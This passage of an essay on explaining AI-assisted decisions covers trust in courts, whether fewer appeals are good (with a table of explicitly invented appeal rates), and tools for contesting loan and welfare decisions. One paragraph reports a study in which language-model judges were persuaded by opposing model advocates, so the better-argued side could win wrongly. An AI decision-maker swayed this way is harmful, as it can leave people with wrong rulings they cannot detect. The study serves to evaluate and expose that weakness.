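The researchers attribute the effect mainly to people feeling respected by the court, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Kizilcec applied the same theory, procedural justice, to disappointed learners. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), people who experienced a fair procedure also trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against a ruling. The effect was not significant among people who strongly blamed external causes for the outcome.

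If respect matters most, a polite message with no real information might work nearly as well as a real explanation. Researchers could add a group that reads such a message, as Eiband and colleagues did with their nutrition app, to see how much of the effect comes from what people learn about the AI.

### Whether fewer appeals are a good result

The court study varied the explanation each group read but not whether the ruling was right, so the groups' answers can't show whether explanations discourage pointless appeals or justified ones.

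Suppose that 100 people lose AI-assisted cases and that 20 of the rulings are wrong. This table compares three situations, using invented appeal rates:

| | Appeals against 80 right rulings | Appeals against 20 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: 60% of people appeal | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reassuring explanation: 45% appeal, whether or not the ruling is right | 36 | 9 | 45 |
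| Informative explanation: 30% appeal against right rulings and 80% against wrong ones | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. Compared with no explanation, the reassuring one leads people to challenge three fewer wrong rulings, while the informative one leads them to challenge four more. A court that counted only total appeals would see that both explanations had saved it work, but not that the reassuring one had left more of its mistakes unchallenged.

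One reason to expect wrong rulings is that language models can be too easy to persuade. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who found that an AI judge can be "talked into a verdict". According to PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026), they used real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Two models argued opposite sides of a case and a third decided it. The researchers varied which models acted as advocates and found that every model they tested was measurably persuadable.

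Judges should respond to good arguments, but being persuadable is a fault if the wrong side wins because it had the better advocate. The losing party could not tell from a general explanation of how the AI works that this had happened.

Even an unsuccessful appeal may have value. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* examines several theories of why it matters that litigants can contest a decision. On a utilitarian view, appeals are worthwhile if they correct enough errors to justify their cost. On a rights-based view, the court may owe people a chance to object whether or not they succeed.

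There is little evidence from real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed research on AI in the UK justice system and found no study of how AI affected the people whose cases involved it. The Dublin participants had only imagined losing. Someone with a home or a job at stake might read an explanation much more critically, would have to consider the cost of an appeal, and might have a lawyer's advice.

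### What people need to challenge a decision

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) imagines a loan applicant who reads that the lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts relative to her income. She knows the reasons but can't tell whether the lender assessed her data accurately, how it treated similar applicants, or whether different data would have changed the result. The paper proposes a right to enter altered data and see whether the decision changes, without access to the model's inner workings. This could give people evidence for an appeal while protecting trade secrets. Pepita Ceelie did much the same when she changed the gender entered into the reconstruction of Rotterdam's welfare model.

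A counterfactual chosen by the company gives less protection. Suppose a lender tells someone that it would have approved their loan if their income had been €2,400 instead of €2,000. If they earn €2,500, they have a strong case, because the lender's record is wrong. If they do earn €2,000, they know what to aim for next time, but not whether the lender's requirement is fair. Several other changes might also have led to approval, so a lender that would rather not discuss gender can mention income instead.

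Even a well-chosen explanation can be hard to use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites the argument that people need statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a person in India may be reading the explanation in a second language on a basic phone.

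*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also recommends letting people see the data the system used about them, submit further information, and try a limited number of alternative inputs. It recommends telling them about predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that perform equally well reach different decisions about the same person. If five of ten equally accurate models would have approved a loan, for example, the applicant could argue that the refusal depended on which model the lender happened to choose. An explanation of the chosen model alone would not reveal that other models would have approved the loan.

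The paper acknowledges that responding to everyone's additional information could be expensive. But it argues that automating decisions at all may be questionable if an organisation cannot support people who want to contest them. Organisations could test this support before relying on it by giving volunteers a mix of correct and incorrect refusals and recording which ones they challenge.
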